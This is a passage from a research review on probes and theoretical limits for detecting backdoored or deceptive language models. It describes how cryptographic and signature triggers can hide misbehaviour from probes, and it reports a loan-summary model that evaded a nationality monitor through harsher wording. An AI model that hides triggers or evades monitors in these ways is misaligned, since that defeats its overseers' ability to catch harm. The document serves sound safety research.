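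The "intent" probe copies Anthropic's method for sleeper agents. It uses two yes-or-no questions and reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. The "belief" probe uses seven longer question-and-answer pairs and reads the activations just before the model's final answer. The table shows how often the probes flagged each Mistral model on weight questions. The last row averages the results for individual layers.

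| Probe | Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent | 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent | 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief | 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. But in those layers it also flags the base model 33% of the time. The base model did nothing wrong, so these flags are false alarms, and a probe with that many false alarms is a poor instrument. In layers 10 to 15, it flags the base model 83% of the time, more often than it flags the Fanatic. The results for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is based on about four prompts.

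The average scores also weaken the claim that the Fanatic leaves no signal. On the probe's scale, 0 matches the deceptive calibration answers and 1 matches the honest ones. At layer 31, the intent probe flagged all three models every time, but the Fanatic averaged −1.23, the Liar −0.86 and the base model 0.42. The Fanatic's average was further from the base model's than the Liar's was, and a lower threshold might have separated both hostile models from the base model.

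The Fanatic averaged about 10 on the belief probe, where honest answers average 1 and the base model averaged about 0.55. The probe's rule flags only low scores, so it counted the Fanatic as honest. A rule that also flagged very high scores would probably have flagged the Fanatic. Some of the difference may come from the Fanatic writing a justification first, so a fair test would compare its scores with the same model's scores on harmless answers in the same format.

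In a control experiment, Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning as the model's own, and the belief probe flagged it every time. Replaying the model's own words through the network reproduced the original scores, which suggests that the high scores came from the wording rather than the act of generating it.

None of this tests the theorem, because the trigger, "questions about weight", is far from pseudorandom, and anyone reading the transcript would notice the hostility. Haralambiev lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question. The experiment supports the more modest claim that a probe for conscious dishonesty may not flag a model that does harm without representing it as dishonest. A developer who wants to catch that harm should train a probe on harmful behaviour or check the output.

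### Two stronger limits on backdoor detection

Some results do cover a detector that can inspect the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input as the trigger.
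3. The attacker writes a second function that gives the opposite answer at the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives a complete description of one function and one input. It is either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability, and the defender has to say which.

Drawing the trigger at random matters because an attacker who could choose it could make the honest and altered functions mirror images of each other, and the defender could then only guess.

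With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which a class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers, which measures how flexible the class is. The defender repeatedly learns a substitute function from random samples, then takes a vote among the substitutes' answers. Because altered inputs are rare, they seldom appear in the samples, so the vote usually recovers the honest answer.

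By contrast, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if f can be any reasonably small circuit. They assume that pseudorandom functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. The attacker uses a scrambled pseudorandom function as f and reverses its output at the trigger.

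Unlike Haralambiev's, this proof covers a defender who can read every intermediate value. But it depends on nobody being able to recognise a wrong answer, because the honest function's answers already look random. By contrast, a reviewer has a chance of noticing when a language model writes insecure code.

Christiano and colleagues also give a case where looking inside a function makes defence easy. A decision tree answers by following a path of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, an exception for one rare input needs an unusually long path, so the defender only has to measure the path's length. Like a probe, this method examines how the function reached its answer and needs only one run.

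Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on backdoor detection that holds regardless of computing power. Their detector must decide whether someone poisoned a model's training data. It is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, but not the distribution of poisoned data. It must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance exceeds a fixed level below 1.

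If there are infinitely many possible data points, no detector is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, the bound by Pichler and colleagues gives a minimum size for the training set. Suppose the distance is at least 0.9 and the acceptable error is 5%. With 10,000 possible data points, the training set needs at least 47 examples. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, it needs more than 10^900.

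If the distribution of the poisoned data is known, detection is an ordinary Neyman–Pearson test, which can be easy. The theorem therefore rules out only a universal detector, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in particular scenarios. A probe trained on examples of one kind of deception isn't meant to be universal, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Pichler and colleagues also criticise most published defences for being tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones, which is why Haralambiev's base-model column is useful.

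| Result | What the detector has | What it can't do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haralambiev | Answers to its queries, without the key or weights | Predict triggers among new inputs | The trigger is a pseudorandom function |
| Christiano and colleagues | A full description of the function, but limited computation | Tell a trigger from an ordinary input | Pseudorandom functions and obfuscation exist, and the trigger is random |
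| Pichler and colleagues | The training data and the exact clean distribution | Detect every kind of poisoning | The poisoned data could look like almost anything |

### Would training produce such a model?

A proof that some model defeats every detector doesn't show that training would produce such a model. Christiano and colleagues think their own construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since even specialists in reverse-engineering networks find them hard to read. They also point out that a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in their construction lacks. A defender with the original key could compute the right answer at the trigger.

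Haralambiev replies that pseudorandom functions are hard to predict on average, not just on a few unusual inputs, and that training models to justify their behaviour pushes them towards this kind of complexity. The first point is true of typical inputs to a pseudorandom trigger, but it doesn't show that training typically produces such triggers. The second is a hypothesis, and a model that reacts to questions about weight provides little support for it.

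Haralambiev's theorem gives a reason to doubt that a model would have a pseudorandom trigger for misbehavior. Training is itself an efficient program, so if no efficient program can learn such a trigger from examples, training a model on examples of when to misbehave can't teach it the trigger. Someone would have to write the function into the weights deliberately, or the model would have to adopt a secret rule that no training example specified.

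Digital signatures offer a more practical way to deliberately hide misbehavior from a probe. Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldwasser and other cryptographers, who used signatures to plant backdoors that nobody can efficiently find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message carries a valid signature from the attacker. The model has to check the signature, so an activation might well show when the check succeeds, and a simple probe could read it. But the developer can't forge a signature, so they have no example of that activation to train the probe on.

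### A state that nobody can label

This problem also arises with strategic deception, where no cryptography is involved. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they can't measure how well a probe detects it, even when they know the probe's false-alarm rate.

A certified false-alarm rate puts no lower limit on detection. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% and flags 1.09% of all runs. If b is the base rate and d the detection rate, the extra alarms show only that b × (d − 1%) = 0.09%. All three rows of this table fit:

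| Base rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 9% | 2% |

The monitor may be catching nearly all of a rare problem or almost none of a common one. More unlabelled runs would make the 1.09% estimate more precise but would not rule out any row.

Labelling behaviour is hard because the same behaviour can have different causes. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical.

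Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess the second, but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

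Even a deliberately wrong answer can be hard to classify as deception. In one test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a one-letter reply. Gemma often gave the wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because it admitted this immediately, the wrong answer looks more like a refusal made to fit the required format than an attempt to deceive.

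Researchers could label a case as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, but the method counts every silent deception as benign, so a probe that catches one is marked as raising a false alarm. If a model states its intention in 30% of its deceptions and a probe catches 95% of those, the probe's overall detection rate could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%, depending on how many silent deceptions it catches. A probe could also score well by detecting the language of scheming in the reasoning, which would be absent in silent cases.

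Another approach is to train a known belief into a model and then get the model to lie about it. Researchers can instil the belief by training the model on documents that present a claim as true. But the training sometimes fails, especially for implausible claims, so researchers have to check what the model actually believes. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, asking it is no longer a reliable check. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that privately believes the user is a woman may give different advice even if it won't state the belief.

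Labels are more trustworthy when an experimenter can change the cause and observe the effect. Denamganaï tested whether a hint caused an answer by running the model again without the hint. Strategic deception has no single phrase to remove, but Smith and colleagues propose testing it similarly, by changing what the model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. This takes careful work for each scenario, and the result may not carry over to another model.

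Even a few confirmed cases would be valuable. If investigators found and confirmed 20 independent strategic lies without using the probe, and the probe detected all 20, they could be 95% confident that its detection rate on lies of that kind is above 86%.
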